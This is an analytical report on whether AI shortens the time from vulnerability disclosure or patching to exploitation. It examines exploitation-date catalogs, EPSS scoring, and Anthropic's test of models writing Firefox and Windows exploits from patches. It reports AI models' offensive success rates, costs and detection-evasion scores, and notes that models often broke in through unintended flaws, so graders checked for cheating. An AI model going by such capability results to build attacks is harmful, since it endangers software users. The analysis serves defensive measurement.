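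The same problem affects records from other catalogs. CIRCL's (2026) entry for CVE-2025-20362, a Cisco flaw, gives 1 June 2026 as the date of the first sighting, but a note in the same entry mentions an attack variant that Cisco had known about since 5 November 2025. Taking the earliest date corrects an error like this only if another record has an earlier date in a date field.

CISA is rarely the first to report an attack. VulnCheck found that CISA was the first source for 19 of the 495 flaws added to VulnCheck's catalog in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck had seen attackers use 61 of the 495 against its decoy machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

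First-hand observations give better dates, but there are only 875 of them. Nearly all come from Shadowserver, an organisation that runs honeypots, which are decoy machines that record attacks on themselves. A honeypot cannot date attacks on other machines, or attacks that happened before it was set up to detect attacks on the flaw. Honeypots also mostly record attempts, and the GCVE (2026) format for exploitation claims counts a verified attempt as exploitation even if it fails. These dates can therefore be earlier than the first successful break-in.

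Another 343 dates come from Telegram channel posts that a language model classified as reports of exploitation. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy have not measured how often the model classifies posts correctly, but each date links to a post that a person can check.

### Days when a whole backlog arrived

Catalogs sometimes add many old flaws at once. CISA listed 287 on its catalog's first day, and Shadowserver's history added 324 on 14 October 2023. The database also imports backlogs, such as the 2,523 entries it took on 19 June 2026 from Previdian, a catalog that compiles public reports. If an entry has no earlier date, the program has to use the import date.

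Bonhomme and Dulaunoy flag any day on which one catalog listed at least 25 vulnerabilities or the database imported at least 25 entries from one catalog. Of the 3,756 exploitation dates, 1,041 fall on flagged days. These dates record when somebody updated a catalog, often years after the attacks began. They would appear as spikes on a chart of exploitation over time, and a reader might mistake a spike in June 2026 for the effect of a new AI model. The study excludes these dates from its intervals.

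### The measured intervals

Removing the 135 flaws with exploitation dates on backlog days leaves 455 of the 590. For 89 of those, the order of patch and exploitation is unknown because both fall on the same day and at least one has no recorded time. The other 366 make up the first two rows of this table.

| Order of the evidence | Vulnerabilities | Median interval | Middle half of the values |
|---|---|---|---|
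| Exploitation, then patch | 59 | 7.6 days | 3.8 to 22.4 days |
| Patch, then exploitation | 307 | 188.3 days | 28.4 to 1,544.4 days |
| Disclosure, then exploitation | 2,389 | 298.0 days | 27.6 to 1,316.8 days |
| Exploitation, then disclosure | 69 | 4.3 days | 1.5 to 24.4 days |
| Disclosure, then public proof of concept | 1,337 | 610.0 days | 75.4 to 1,593.0 days |

The 7.6 days in the first row could be too high or too low as an estimate of how long users typically waited for a patch while attacks were under way. Of the 59 exploitation dates, 50 are catalog listings, and 42 of the patch dates are Red Hat's. The true wait was longer if the attacks began before the listing, and shorter if the original developers released a fix before Red Hat did, but nobody knows the size of either error.

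The 307 flaws in the second row matter most for n-days because their patches came first. Their median interval is 188 days, but most of these intervals end when a catalog eventually listed the flaw, so the median does not show that attackers take half a year to exploit a patched flaw. The median also depends heavily on the weaker sources. Leaving out the flaws whose exploitation date came from a Telegram post lowers it to 128 days, while the 7.6-day median stays the same.

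The 610 days in the last row far exceed the median of two days that Householder and colleagues found. CIRCL's database includes only code that appeared in the Exploit-DB archive or in the channels CIRCL monitors. If somebody published an exploit elsewhere on the second day and it reached the archive two years later, the database would have only the later date.

### How medians of 298 days and zero can both be right

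The Zero Day Clock's median for 2025 is zero days, and this study's median is 298 days. Both can be correct, even for the same flaws. Suppose attackers have exploited ten vulnerabilities. Five became public in 2025, with delays of 0, 0, 0, 10 and 100 days before exploitation. The other five are older, with delays of 200, 400, 800, 1,200 and 1,600 days. The Clock's method takes the median of the 2025 flaws separately, which gives 0 days. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's method pools all ten but leaves out the three zeros, because it includes only cases where exploitation clearly came after disclosure. This gives a median of 400 days.

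In the real data, leaving out the zeros and negative values accounts for the smaller part of the difference. Of the 2,715 exploitation dates outside the backlog days, 2,389 came after disclosure. Even if the other 326 all came on or before the day of disclosure, including them would leave the median above 27 days.

The age of the flaws matters more. A quarter of the intervals in the third row are longer than 1,316 days (about three and a half years), and no flaw published in 2025 can have had a delay that long yet. The pooled median of 298 days falls between the medians for 2019 and 2020 in Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide*.

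The starting dates also differ. The Clock counts from the CVE record, while Bonhomme and Dulaunoy count from the earliest dated public record, such as a vendor's advisory. Using the earliest record can make the interval longer but not shorter.

Neither median shows whether attackers now exploit new vulnerabilities faster than they used to. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy published the dates for every vulnerability, so others can make the fixed-period comparison described earlier, but most of the exploitation dates would still be the dates when vulnerabilities were listed as exploited.

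### When published exploits counted as attacks

In the first run of the measurement, on 28 October 2026, 2,225 of the 5,620 exploitation dates (40%) were wrongly based on when somebody published exploit code in Exploit-DB. The program that collected these entries had stored each one as a sighting of exploitation because the list of sighting types then had no option for a proof of concept. GCVE now treats "published-proof-of-concept" and "exploited" as separate types and states that neither implies the other.

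Relabelling the entries changed the results a great deal:

| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities with exploitation evidence | 5,620 | 3,574 |
| Apparently exploited before disclosure | 458 | 86 |
| Median from exploitation to a later patch | 39.5 days | 10.6 days |

About 2,000 vulnerabilities dropped out because the database had no evidence that anyone had attacked them. Four fifths of the supposed cases of exploitation before disclosure also dropped out.

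Counting an exploit's publication as exploitation would be especially harmful in a study of AI uplift. If AI agents make it easy to write exploits, researchers will probably publish more of them, and sooner. The database would show attacks speeding up even if attackers had not changed their behaviour. The error can also spread between projects. For example, an earlier version of the Zero Day Clock method used CIRCL's sightings as exploit dates.

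Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found other errors in the same way. For 375 of its entries, Previdian had used the CVE record's publication time, to the second, as the listing date. Taking these dates literally raised the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure from 69 to 157, most of them by a fraction of a second. These listing dates could fall before the first attack, so they were not even an upper bound on when exploitation began. The database had also replaced about 3,600 Red Hat advisories with copies from SUSE, another Linux distributor. Restoring the originals moved 49 patch dates earlier and added 12 new ones.

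Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could make these corrections because every date could be traced to a record, and none of the corrections changed a formula. Jericho suspected that the Zero Day Clock's trend mostly reflected skewed data but considered this nearly impossible to prove without the site's raw data.

### The dates publishers would have to release

The most useful addition would be the date of the first observed attack, separate from the listing date. Jericho argues that CISA must know this date for some flaws and has no reason to withhold it, since publishing it would help defenders without helping attackers. For many attacks, though, nobody may know the exact day. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy note that Mandiant's analysts often found first exploitation dated only to a month or a quarter, if at all.

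Measuring the time from patch to attack also requires developers to provide the date of the first release that contains the fix. Vendors would have to add the dates they received and acknowledged a report. A draft GCVE format for handling timelines already has fields for all of these events.

Other formats are moving the same way. *Issue #782* (Santos, 2024) proposed adding an optional field to CSAF, the standard format for machine-readable advisories, for the date of the first known exploitation. The field would exclude exploitation in laboratories and would be separate from the disclosure date. Some committee members opposed it, but *New Issue*, in a later comment by Ziemek, refers to a field called "first_known_exploitation_dates", which suggests that the proposal has progressed. VulnCheck's *Exploitation Timelines* already separate the day a flaw became public, the day its CVE record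 appeared and the day evidence of exploitation became public. The last is still the date of a report, which may come well after the attack.

### What better dates could reveal about AI

The data is currently far too sparse to measure AI uplift. Only 22 vulnerabilities have both a patch date and a first-hand observation of exploitation. Attackers exploited 5 of these before the patch was released, leaving at most 17 that could show how quickly attackers exploit a patched flaw. Those 17 cases are spread over several years and are too few to compare the periods before and after capable AI agents became available.

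If publishers released the missing dates for hundreds of flaws a year, analysts could measure the time from patch to first observed attack directly. They could compare flaws of the same kind and severity, and check whether the interval shortened after a new model became available. This would keep a changing share of zero-days or a surge of new disclosures from looking like a change in speed, as each can in the yearly averages. Analysts would still have to allow for changes in detection, since a larger network of honeypots will record the first attack sooner even if attackers are no faster.

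Better dates would not show why the interval had shortened. GCVE's format for exploitation claims has fields for the victims' countries and industries, the type of evidence and the observer's confidence, but no dedicated field for whether the attacker used AI. A separate GCVE extension records the use of AI, but only in writing or analysing the vulnerability record. An investigator could describe an attacker's use of AI in the free-form details, but analysts could not reliably count such notes across catalogs.

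The database also does not record when an attacker finishes a working exploit, because attackers rarely announce it. Faster exploit writing would therefore show up in the database only if attacks also came sooner.

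## EPSS and the prediction of which flaws will be exploited

Records of first attacks are scarce, but security companies detect attempts to exploit thousands of vulnerabilities every month. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses these detections to estimate the probability that somebody will try to exploit each published CVE in the next 30 days. Another way to look for AI's effect is therefore to check whether attackers exploit many more flaws than a model of their past behaviour predicted. But the scores cannot show how quickly attackers act within the 30 days, and outsiders lack the data to check the predictions properly.

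### How EPSS produces a score

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes EPSS scores daily for free. In early 2020 it set up a special interest group for EPSS, which had 170 members by the time *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) appeared. Empirical Security, a company whose staff helped create EPSS, trains and runs the model.

According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), the model's inputs include the vendor, the age of the flaw, keywords in its description, severity metrics, online mentions and public exploit code. FIRST does not share the underlying data or the code. One member of the interest group complains on a CERT/CC wiki that members see no more of the process than any visitor to the EPSS website.

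*Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, explains how EPSS is trained. A few monitoring companies supply records of exploitation activity on their customers' networks, and the model learns which features of a flaw tend to precede such activity. The records are used only as the outcome to predict, never as an input. When the developers included past attacks as an input, the model became better at recognising flaws that attackers had already used and worse at predicting new ones. A flaw under attack today can therefore have a low score, and FIRST tells users to trust evidence of exploitation over the score.

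The records include both successful and failed attempts. Scanning the internet for a flaw that everyone has patched still counts as exploitation activity. This helps explain why EPSS had evidence for about 12,000 vulnerabilities a month in 2025, while CIRCL's database had evidence for only 3,758 in total.

| Version | Year | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2021 | 16 variables, simple enough for a spreadsheet |
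| 2 | 2022 | Machine learning with over 1,000 variables |
| 3 | 2023 | About 1,500 variables and much better accuracy |
| 4 | 2025 | Malware and endpoint detections added to the exploitation data |
| 5 | 2026 | Better recognition of exploit code, refined calibration |

Version 4 added thousands of flaws used in ransomware and other malware, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS*. This widened what counts as exploitation, so a higher count of exploited flaws after March 2025 does not by itself mean that attackers became more active.

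### Coverage, efficiency and calibration

Three measures describe how well a rule for choosing which flaws to patch works. Effort is the share of all flaws that the rule selects. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that it catches, and efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers go on to exploit. An invented set of 1,000 flaws shows how they relate:

| EPSS score | Flaws | Expected number exploited in 30 days |
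|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 90 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 900 | 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 23 |

A company that patches everything with a score of 0.10 or more patches 100 flaws, an effort of 10%. It can expect 14 of them to be exploited, so its efficiency is 14%. Its coverage is 14 out of 23, or 61%.

The right-hand column is only correct if the scores are calibrated, meaning that attackers exploit about 10% of the flaws scored 0.10, and so on. Calibration is separate from ranking. If the model doubled every score, the company would still patch the same 100 flaws in the same order, but the expected total would be 46 instead of 23.

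If EPSS scores are calibrated, their sum is the expected number of flaws that attackers will exploit in the next 30 days. Suppose the sum is 23. If each flaw is exploited independently of the others, the standard deviation is about 4.4, so chance is enough to explain a count of 25, but a count of 35 would be hard to attribute to chance. Real counts vary more than this because attacks are less independent. For example, one piece of malware can bring exploits for ten flaws into use on the same day.

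Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares version 4 with the common rule of patching every flaw that scores at least 7 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which measures severity. The CVSS rule selected 50.7% of flaws for patching. These included 74.6% of the flaws with exploitation activity in the following month, but only about 6% of the selected flaws had such activity. EPSS reached roughly the same coverage by selecting 6% of flaws, 47% of which had exploitation activity.

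EPSS version 5 replaced version 4 on 15 June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports its performance as a single ranking score, on which a perfect model would get 1 and random guessing about 0.025. On data for 4 May 2026, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633, an improvement of 23%. Empirical Security published no coverage or efficiency figures with the announcement, so readers cannot calculate how many patches the improvement would save or how many attacks it would prevent.

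### Estimating past exploitation from old scores

EPSS looks 30 days ahead. Mell and Spring proposed a way to look back, called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), which estimates the probability that somebody has already observed exploitation of a flaw. It divides the flaw's history into 30-day windows and takes the EPSS score p from the first day of each:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − w₁p₁)(1 − w₂p₂) … (1 − wₙpₙ)

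The weight w is 1 for a full window. The last window may be shorter, and its weight is its length in days divided by 30. Each bracket is the probability that a window passes without observed exploitation, so their product is the probability that no exploitation is observed in any window.

CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in a WordPress plugin, had 20 windows by December 2024. Its EPSS score never rose above 0.16 and mostly stayed near 0.05, but its LEV was 0.70 because LEV combines the small probabilities from all the windows.

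Summing LEV over many flaws gives the expected number that attackers have exploited so far. For the 66,125 CVEs published after version 3 of EPSS began in March 2023, the sum was 1,006, or 1.5%, on 16 January 2025. Adding CVEs from the preceding 13 months, which had some scores from version 2, raised the total to 4,410 out of 94,440. The added flaws had an expected exploitation rate of 12%, eight times that of the newer ones. Mell and Spring say the two estimates differ because attackers have had less time to exploit the newer flaws, and note that version 2 was less accurate. Age alone probably cannot explain an eightfold difference, since the older flaws had been public for only about two and a half times as long on average.

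Mell and Spring present LEV as a lower bound, because past exploitation makes further exploitation more likely and EPSS ignores it. They also list errors that would make LEV too high, including badly calibrated scores and the assumption that windows are independent. The independence assumption can cause a large overestimate. Suppose 100 flaws each keep a score of 0.05 for 20 months, and attackers exploit the same five every month and never touch the other 95. The scores are perfectly calibrated, because 5% of the flaws are exploited each month. But each flaw's LEV is 0.64, so the formula predicts 64 exploited flaws when the true number is five.

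Mell and Spring say LEV's margin of error is unknown, and they asked industry partners for the exploitation data needed to measure it. LEV also can't replace a catalog of exploited flaws, because even a list of every flaw with a LEV above 0.1 included at most 60% of the flaws in CISA's catalog.

### What the scores could reveal about AI

EPSS predicts whether exploitation activity will occur within 30 days. If AI agents moved an attack from day 25 to day 2, the prediction would be just as correct and the observed total would not change. Only attacks that AI moved across the 30-day boundary, or that would not otherwise have happened, could change either one. The method is therefore better suited to detecting whether attackers use more flaws than to measuring how soon they use them.

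Measuring AI's effect against EPSS predictions also requires a model that stays fixed. Suppose attackers using AI start to exploit 35 of the 1,000 flaws each month instead of 23. An old model would keep predicting 23, so the excess of 12 would be visible. Once the developers retrain the model on the new attacks, it would predict 35 and the gap would disappear, although AI would still be causing the 12 additional flaws to be exploited.

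The daily EPSS files from late March 2025 to the end of April 2026 all carry the same model identifier, so for over a year the scores changed only because their inputs did. Version 5 then changed scores by itself. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213*, a history of one flaw's scores, shows a jump from 0.04% to 0.71% on the day the new version started, and its *CVE-2026-5613* shows another from 0.09% to 0.69%. Two flaws may not be typical, but if 1,000 flaws had jumps of this size, the expected number exploited would rise by about six without any change in attackers' behaviour. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) sensibly advises recording the model version and date with every score.

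Empirical Security trained EPSS version 5 partly "with the Mythos crisis in mind" (*Latest version of the industry’s leading exploitation prediction model*, 2026). It expected Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that finds and exploits software flaws, to bring many new disclosures. Training for this makes sense for people deciding what to patch, but it makes version 5 a poor baseline for measuring what changed.

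AI can also affect the inputs to EPSS. VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 public proofs of concept and write-ups by mid-August 2026, compared with just over 20,000 in all of 2025. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that AI-made fakes are now common for prominent flaws. Even more often, a repository contains a polished AI write-up or a placeholder but no exploit code. If EPSS counted this material as working exploits, it would raise the scores of flaws that attackers had no new way to exploit. The resulting rise in the predicted total would hide some of AI's effect if observed exploitation rose too, and would make exploitation look unexpectedly low if it did not. Version 5 recognizes exploit code better, which should reduce this error.

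### Whether prediction has become harder

If exploits become easier to write, attackers could become less predictable, because they would no longer need to concentrate on flaws that are easy to exploit or already have public exploit code. There is little evidence so far, and it is mixed.

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested EPSS version 4 on CVEs published between mid-March and December 2025 and on CVEs from the first quarter of 2026. They reconstructed every flaw's score as it stood 30 days after publication and selected the top 5%. That selection included 16 of the 40 flaws from the first group that CISA added to its catalog over the next 180 days, and 3 of the 11 from the second.

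Coverage fell from 40% to 27%, but this is weak evidence that the true rate declined. If it had stayed at 40%, three or fewer of 11 flaws would still be caught about 30% of the time. A ranking by CVSS caught 5 of 40 and then 4 of 11, but this apparent improvement is no stronger evidence of a real change. In the second group, 1,434 flaws with a severity of 9.8 tied for the last 589 places, so breaking the tie differently could have changed the number caught to anything from one to five.

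A prediction made after 30 days often comes too late. In the same data, CISA had already listed 92 of the 2025 flaws by then, more than twice as many as it added in the following 180 days. Martinuz and Ceravolo's counts also allow a rough test of whether CISA listed flaws from early 2026 faster than those from 2025, with equal observation periods for both groups. Of the flaws listed within 187 days, CISA listed 54% in the first week for 2025 (70 of 130) and 63% for early 2026 (27 of 43). With only 43 flaws in the 2026 group, chance could easily produce this nine-point difference. The counts also use listing dates, which can lag behind the attacks.

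In the first days after a flaw is published, EPSS relies mainly on the type of flaw and who makes the software, since exploit code and online discussion may not have appeared yet. CVE-2025-68613 had an EPSS score of 0.035 a week after publication and 0.638 at 30 days, and CISA listed it about seven weeks after that. *Compute-Budgeted Exploitability Evidence Graphs for Prospective Vulnerability Triage* (2026) cites recent work showing that prediction at disclosure is harder than retrospective scores suggest. If AI shortens the time to an attack, more attacks will happen in this early period, when the scores are least informative.

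Empirical Security has better data, but what it has published doesn't settle the question. EPSS version 3 lost a little accuracy between 2023 and 2025, so some decay is normal. Version 5's lead over version 4 in May 2026 may come from better methods or from newer training data that reflects how attackers have changed. To show which, Empirical Security would have to report how version 4 performed on the same measure when it was new.

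In autumn 2026 Empirical Security reported that disclosures had more than tripled during the year, that the number of exploited flaws had not risen as fast, and that exploited flaws were easier to spot than the number of disclosures suggested. This suggests that prediction still works, though the company has a commercial interest in the result. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery, roughly the same rate as for all flaws in the first half of 2026. So flaws found with AI do not yet seem to need a different base rate, though this count does not cover attackers' own use of AI.

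### Forecasting activity around a single flaw

A more direct approach is to forecast the daily activity around each vulnerability and then look for departures from the forecast. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) tried this in *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings*, using the sightings that CIRCL collects.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy began with SARIMAX, a standard method that extrapolates trends and regular patterns. It usually needs 50 to 100 observations, but a newly disclosed flaw might have 10 to 15 days of data, with zeros on most days and a sudden spike when somebody publishes an exploit. The method treated spikes as trends. Some forecasts fell below zero, and the uncertainty ranges often spanned several orders of magnitude. Poisson regression, which is designed for counts and cannot predict negative values, gave steadier results, though Bonhomme and Dulaunoy regard its forecasts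 as general trends rather than precise predictions.

They also fitted simple curves. For a flaw that is losing attention, they used exponential decay:

y(t) = a·e^(−bt) + c

Here y is the number of sightings on day t, b sets how fast activity fades, and c is the level at which it settles. With a = 40, b = 0.3 and c = 2, the forecast falls from 42 sightings on day 0 to about 4 on day 10. For a flaw whose activity is rising, they used a logistic curve, which climbs quickly and then levels off. A program can choose between the two curves by checking whether recent sightings are rising or falling.

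In a test on CVE-2025-59287, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy withheld the data after 1 November 2025 and used the Poisson model to forecast it. The forecast was too high because the model missed a sudden drop in activity. With errors like these, the effect of attackers' use of AI on activity would have to be very large before anyone could distinguish it from a bad forecast. The model also gives a published proof of concept or a social media discussion the same weight as an attack.

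FIRST's larger-scale forecasts predict how many flaws people will disclose, but the number attackers exploit need not grow in proportion. SecurityBrief quotes Éireann Leverett, the lead member of FIRST's forecasting team, as saying that the challenge for defenders is verifying, coordinating and prioritising flaws rather than discovering them.

### Ranking flaws when exploits are cheap

The growth in disclosures strengthens the case for ranking. If EPSS version 4's proportions held for the 10,740 disclosures Greig reports for August 2026, the CVSS rule would select about 5,400 and EPSS about 640, for similar coverage. Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching more precision* argues that sorting by severity alone uses limited staff time on hypothetical attacks, since attackers may never exploit a flaw rated 9.8 but may already be exploiting one rated 7.2.

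However, rankings differ widely between scoring systems. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* describes a comparison of EPSS with three other systems, including Microsoft's exploitability ratings, on 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of every system.

Ranking saves work because attackers use only a small share of flaws. They use so few partly because writing an exploit takes skill and time. If AI greatly reduces the skill and time needed, attackers may find more flaws worth exploiting. In the invented set of 1,000, suppose attackers exploit 27 of the 900 flaws scored 0.01 instead of 9, and exploit the same number of the other 100 as before. By patching the top 100, the company still fixes 14 exploited flaws, but now out of 41, so its coverage falls from 61% to 34% while its efficiency stays the same.

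Speed is a separate problem, and Rapid7 (2026) warns that faster exploitation leaves organisations much less time to assess and prioritise flaws. CrowdSec, which sells data on current attacks, argues in *How to prioritise CVEs by real exploitation, beyond CVSS, EPSS and KEV* (2026) that the most dangerous attacks come in the first hours and days, and that organisations should use such data to decide which flaws to address first. Empirical Security sells a competing product with hourly updates, and its *Empirical Foundation* calls the free daily scores "the floor". Live data can move a flaw up the list only after attacks have begun.

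The number of exploited flaws has not risen along with the number disclosed, so there is little sign yet that attackers are exploiting the low-scoring majority. Empirical Security already holds exploitation records that could test this more directly, but it would need to keep running EPSS version 4 and report each month how many flaws attackers exploited at each score level. A rise concentrated among the lowest scores would be the clearest sign that attackers were choosing different flaws because exploits had become easier to write.

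## Anthropic's test of turning patches into exploits

Public records rarely show when an attacker finished writing an exploit, but researchers can time that step in a laboratory. In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues published a test in which Anthropic's models tried to turn 39 recent security patches into exploits, 18 for the Firefox browser and 21 for Windows. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote working exploits for 16 of the patched flaws and needed just under an hour for the first one in Firefox. This is strong evidence that AI has shortened exploit writing, but weaker evidence that attacks will start sooner, because the test ended as soon as an exploit worked.

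### The human times used for comparison

The study had no human participants. For comparison, Xiao and colleagues cite Mandiant's 2020 analysis of n-days, in which 16 of 25 took a month or more to exploit. They also cite the WannaCry worm, which struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and the public exploit for Citrix Bleed in 2023, which took about two weeks.

These intervals include more than the time spent writing an exploit. WannaCry's makers reused an exploit that had leaked from the US National Security Agency, so the 59 days do not measure how long it takes to write one. A faster model can shorten only the time attackers spend writing the exploit.

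The 2024 GPT-4 agent discussed earlier relied on written descriptions of the flaws. In 2026, Anthropic tested whether models could develop exploits starting from the patch.

### The Firefox results

All 18 Firefox patches were for the browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code in web pages. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, shipped them in February and March 2026. Each model received the patch and the program before and after the fix, but not Mozilla's private bug report. It had no internet access, so it could not look up anyone else's exploit. Six models made three attempts at each flaw.

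The models first had to produce a proof of concept, here a crash caused by the flaw. Mythos Preview produced one for 14 of the 18 flaws, the first after about 12 minutes, the thirteenth within 40 minutes and the last after roughly three hours. Opus 4.8, a model Anthropic sold to the public, produced 11. Opus 4.5 produced only 2, although it came out five months before Mythos Preview, going by dates from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

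The models then tried to turn these crashes into exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded with eight, in roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 succeeded with two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 with one each, and the other two models with none. Opus 4.8 found almost 80% as many crashes as Mythos Preview but wrote only a quarter as many exploits, so counting only crashes would have hidden most of the difference between them.

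Xiao and colleagues also measured reliability by giving the three best models 50 attempts at a proof of concept for each flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on 7 of the 18 flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so on only one. An attacker can make up for an unreliable model by trying again. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49% with three attempts and 89% with ten.

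The study tested every model on the same flaws under the same conditions, so it cleanly measures how much better one model is than another, but not how much a model helps a person.

### The Windows results and Microsoft's ratings

Windows is a harder target because Microsoft does not publish its source code. The models had to work from the compiled program, which lacks the names and structure that make source code readable. They also had Microsoft's public advisory for each flaw. The 21 flaws dated from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised exploits for them.

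All 21 were "local elevation of privilege" flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system. These flaws let someone who can already run programs from a limited account take full control of the machine.

| | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Mythos Preview: proofs of concept | 14 | 18 |
| Mythos Preview: first proof of concept | About 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Mythos Preview: all proofs of concept | Roughly 3 hours | Within 6 hours |
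| Mythos Preview: exploits | 8 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8: proofs of concept | 11 | 15 |
| Opus 4.8: exploits | 2 | 0 |

The 18 Windows proofs of concept cost about $2,200 in model usage fees, and the eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. An attacker could not count on getting an exploit for a particular flaw at that price, since 13 of the 21 flaws yielded none. Opus 4.8 completed parts of an exploit in several attempts but never a whole one.

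The samples are small, so the success rates are uncertain. Even if the flaws were a random sample of their kind, eight successes out of 18 would be consistent with a true rate of about 22% to 69%, and eight out of 21 with a true rate of about 18% to 62%.

Microsoft rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and many companies use such ratings to decide what to patch first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws "Exploitation Less Likely" or "Exploitation Unlikely". Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept for 13 of those 14, and a full exploit for one rated "Exploitation Unlikely". Xiao and colleagues suggest that Microsoft may have to change its ratings, which it calibrated to human researchers.

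The 13 out of 14 result gives that suggestion some support, but less than it appears to, because the ratings concern exploitation and a crash is not an exploit. Mythos Preview also produced proofs of concept for five of the seven flaws with higher ratings, so the ratings did not predict which flaws it could use to cause a crash. A better test would compare how many full exploits it wrote in each group, but eight exploits are too few for a reliable comparison. Even a successful exploit in the laboratory would not make a rating wrong, since attackers may have no interest in using the flaw.

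### How the graders checked for false successes

For Firefox, an automatic grader ran each submission on a vulnerable and a patched version of the program. A proof of concept counted only if it crashed the vulnerable version and not the patched one, because a crash in both would come from some other bug. An exploit had to retrieve a random secret from a file that the engine should never let JavaScript read, and it also had to work only on the vulnerable version. The model could not guess the secret, so retrieving it proved that the exploit had bypassed the engine's restrictions.

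For Windows, the grader rebuilt each submission and ran it from a limited account on a fresh copy of the system. It then checked whether the system had crashed or the account had gained full control. A language model also reviewed each attempt to catch cheating and confirm that the exploit used the assigned flaw.

Models often use a different flaw from the intended one. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ExploitGym, a test that university researchers built from 898 patched flaws. Mythos Preview broke into 226 of the targets but used the intended flaw in only 157. If the test had counted break-ins through other flaws, Mythos Preview's score would have been 44% higher, and Opus 4.6's would have risen from 15 to 36.

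The Firefox count is slightly more trustworthy than the Windows count. Running a Firefox exploit on the patched version shows mechanically whether the exploit depends on the flaw, while the Windows check relies partly on a language model's judgement.

### What the reported hours include

The reported times are for many attempts run in parallel. Mythos Preview produced 13 Firefox proofs of concept in 40 minutes, but the fastest took about 12 minutes, so producing all 13 one after another would have taken more than two and a half hours. Similarly, "eight exploits in roughly 12 hours" means that the slowest of the eight took that long. Producing all eight one at a time would take much longer.

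For each flaw, the times also come from the fastest of three attempts. The Firefox exploit times add the fastest proof of concept to the fastest exploit built on it. Suppose the three attempts at a proof of concept took 12, 30 and 90 minutes, and the three attempts at an exploit took 50 minutes, 4 hours and 9 hours. The reported time would be 62 minutes, but the median times add up to four and a half hours. An attacker who can afford to run three attempts at once gets the fastest result, so the reported time is a reasonable estimate for a well-funded attacker. It is too short for an attacker who can pay for only one attempt.

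The measured times exclude some preparation. Processing the full set of Windows files took about two hours of computer time. Even if all of that had to finish first, the first Windows proof of concept would have arrived about two and a half hours after the patch. A larger omission is the time people spent building the test system, part of which came from Anthropic's earlier work with Mozilla.

Xiao and colleagues also chose the patches, so their 2026 test did not measure how long it takes to find security fixes among other code changes. They point out that Mythos Preview could have had its first Firefox exploit within an hour of the fix becoming public, 18 days before Mozilla released the patched browser. But an attacker watching Firefox's public code would first have to recognize the change as a security fix. At the rates that Barth and colleagues measured in 2011, 19 days of work on Firefox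 would include about 730 changes, six or seven of them security fixes. The other changes do little to hide the fixes, so the search probably adds little time.

These omissions do not overturn the main finding, because they add only hours or perhaps days to a process that Xiao and colleagues say used to take experts weeks. But they weaken the claim that a lone operator can now turn a month's patches into exploits in one afternoon. Mythos Preview failed to exploit more than half of the flaws in each set, and its slowest Firefox exploit took about half a day.

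The test also doesn't establish that the operator needs "no specialized expertise", because security researchers built the system and set the tasks. The closest evidence is an anecdote from Anthropic that its engineers without security training obtained working exploits from Mythos Preview overnight. Measuring this properly would require a controlled comparison like the one described earlier, with beginners as well as experts.

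### From a working exploit to an attack

The tested flaws would rarely be enough for an attack alone. The Firefox test used only the JavaScript engine, not the full browser, which has further barriers between a web page and the rest of the computer. The engine is the most common entry point for attacks on browsers, but an attacker who compromises it usually needs a second flaw to control the machine. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who is already running programs on the machine, so an attacker would first have to gain access by other means.

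A later model has also overcome the browser's other defenses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra built a complete attack on a hardened browser in tests. When the browser opened a web page file, the attack ran commands on the computer. Astra found the flaws itself, so this was a zero-day result and does not show how long it would take to build the same attack from patches.

The sample also contained no flaws in internet-facing servers or website software, such as the content management systems prominent in VulnCheck's catalog. Such flaws lead to many large-scale attacks, and people can often write exploits for them much faster than for flaws in a browser engine or a kernel. A model might succeed with more of them, but it would save less time on each.

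Xiao and colleagues did not measure how long it takes to find targets, deliver the exploit or avoid detection. They argue that exploit writing was the step most limited by scarce expertise, which is plausible for kernels and browsers. Once exploit writing takes hours, however, the other steps take most of the remaining time, so an even faster model would bring the attack forward very little.

Results for the other steps are uneven. The security company Irregular tested Astra on separate challenges for different attack skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 52% in evading detection, compared with 51% for the earlier model. Irregular also found that Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account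 of the browser attack unless the two companies used different standards of hardening.

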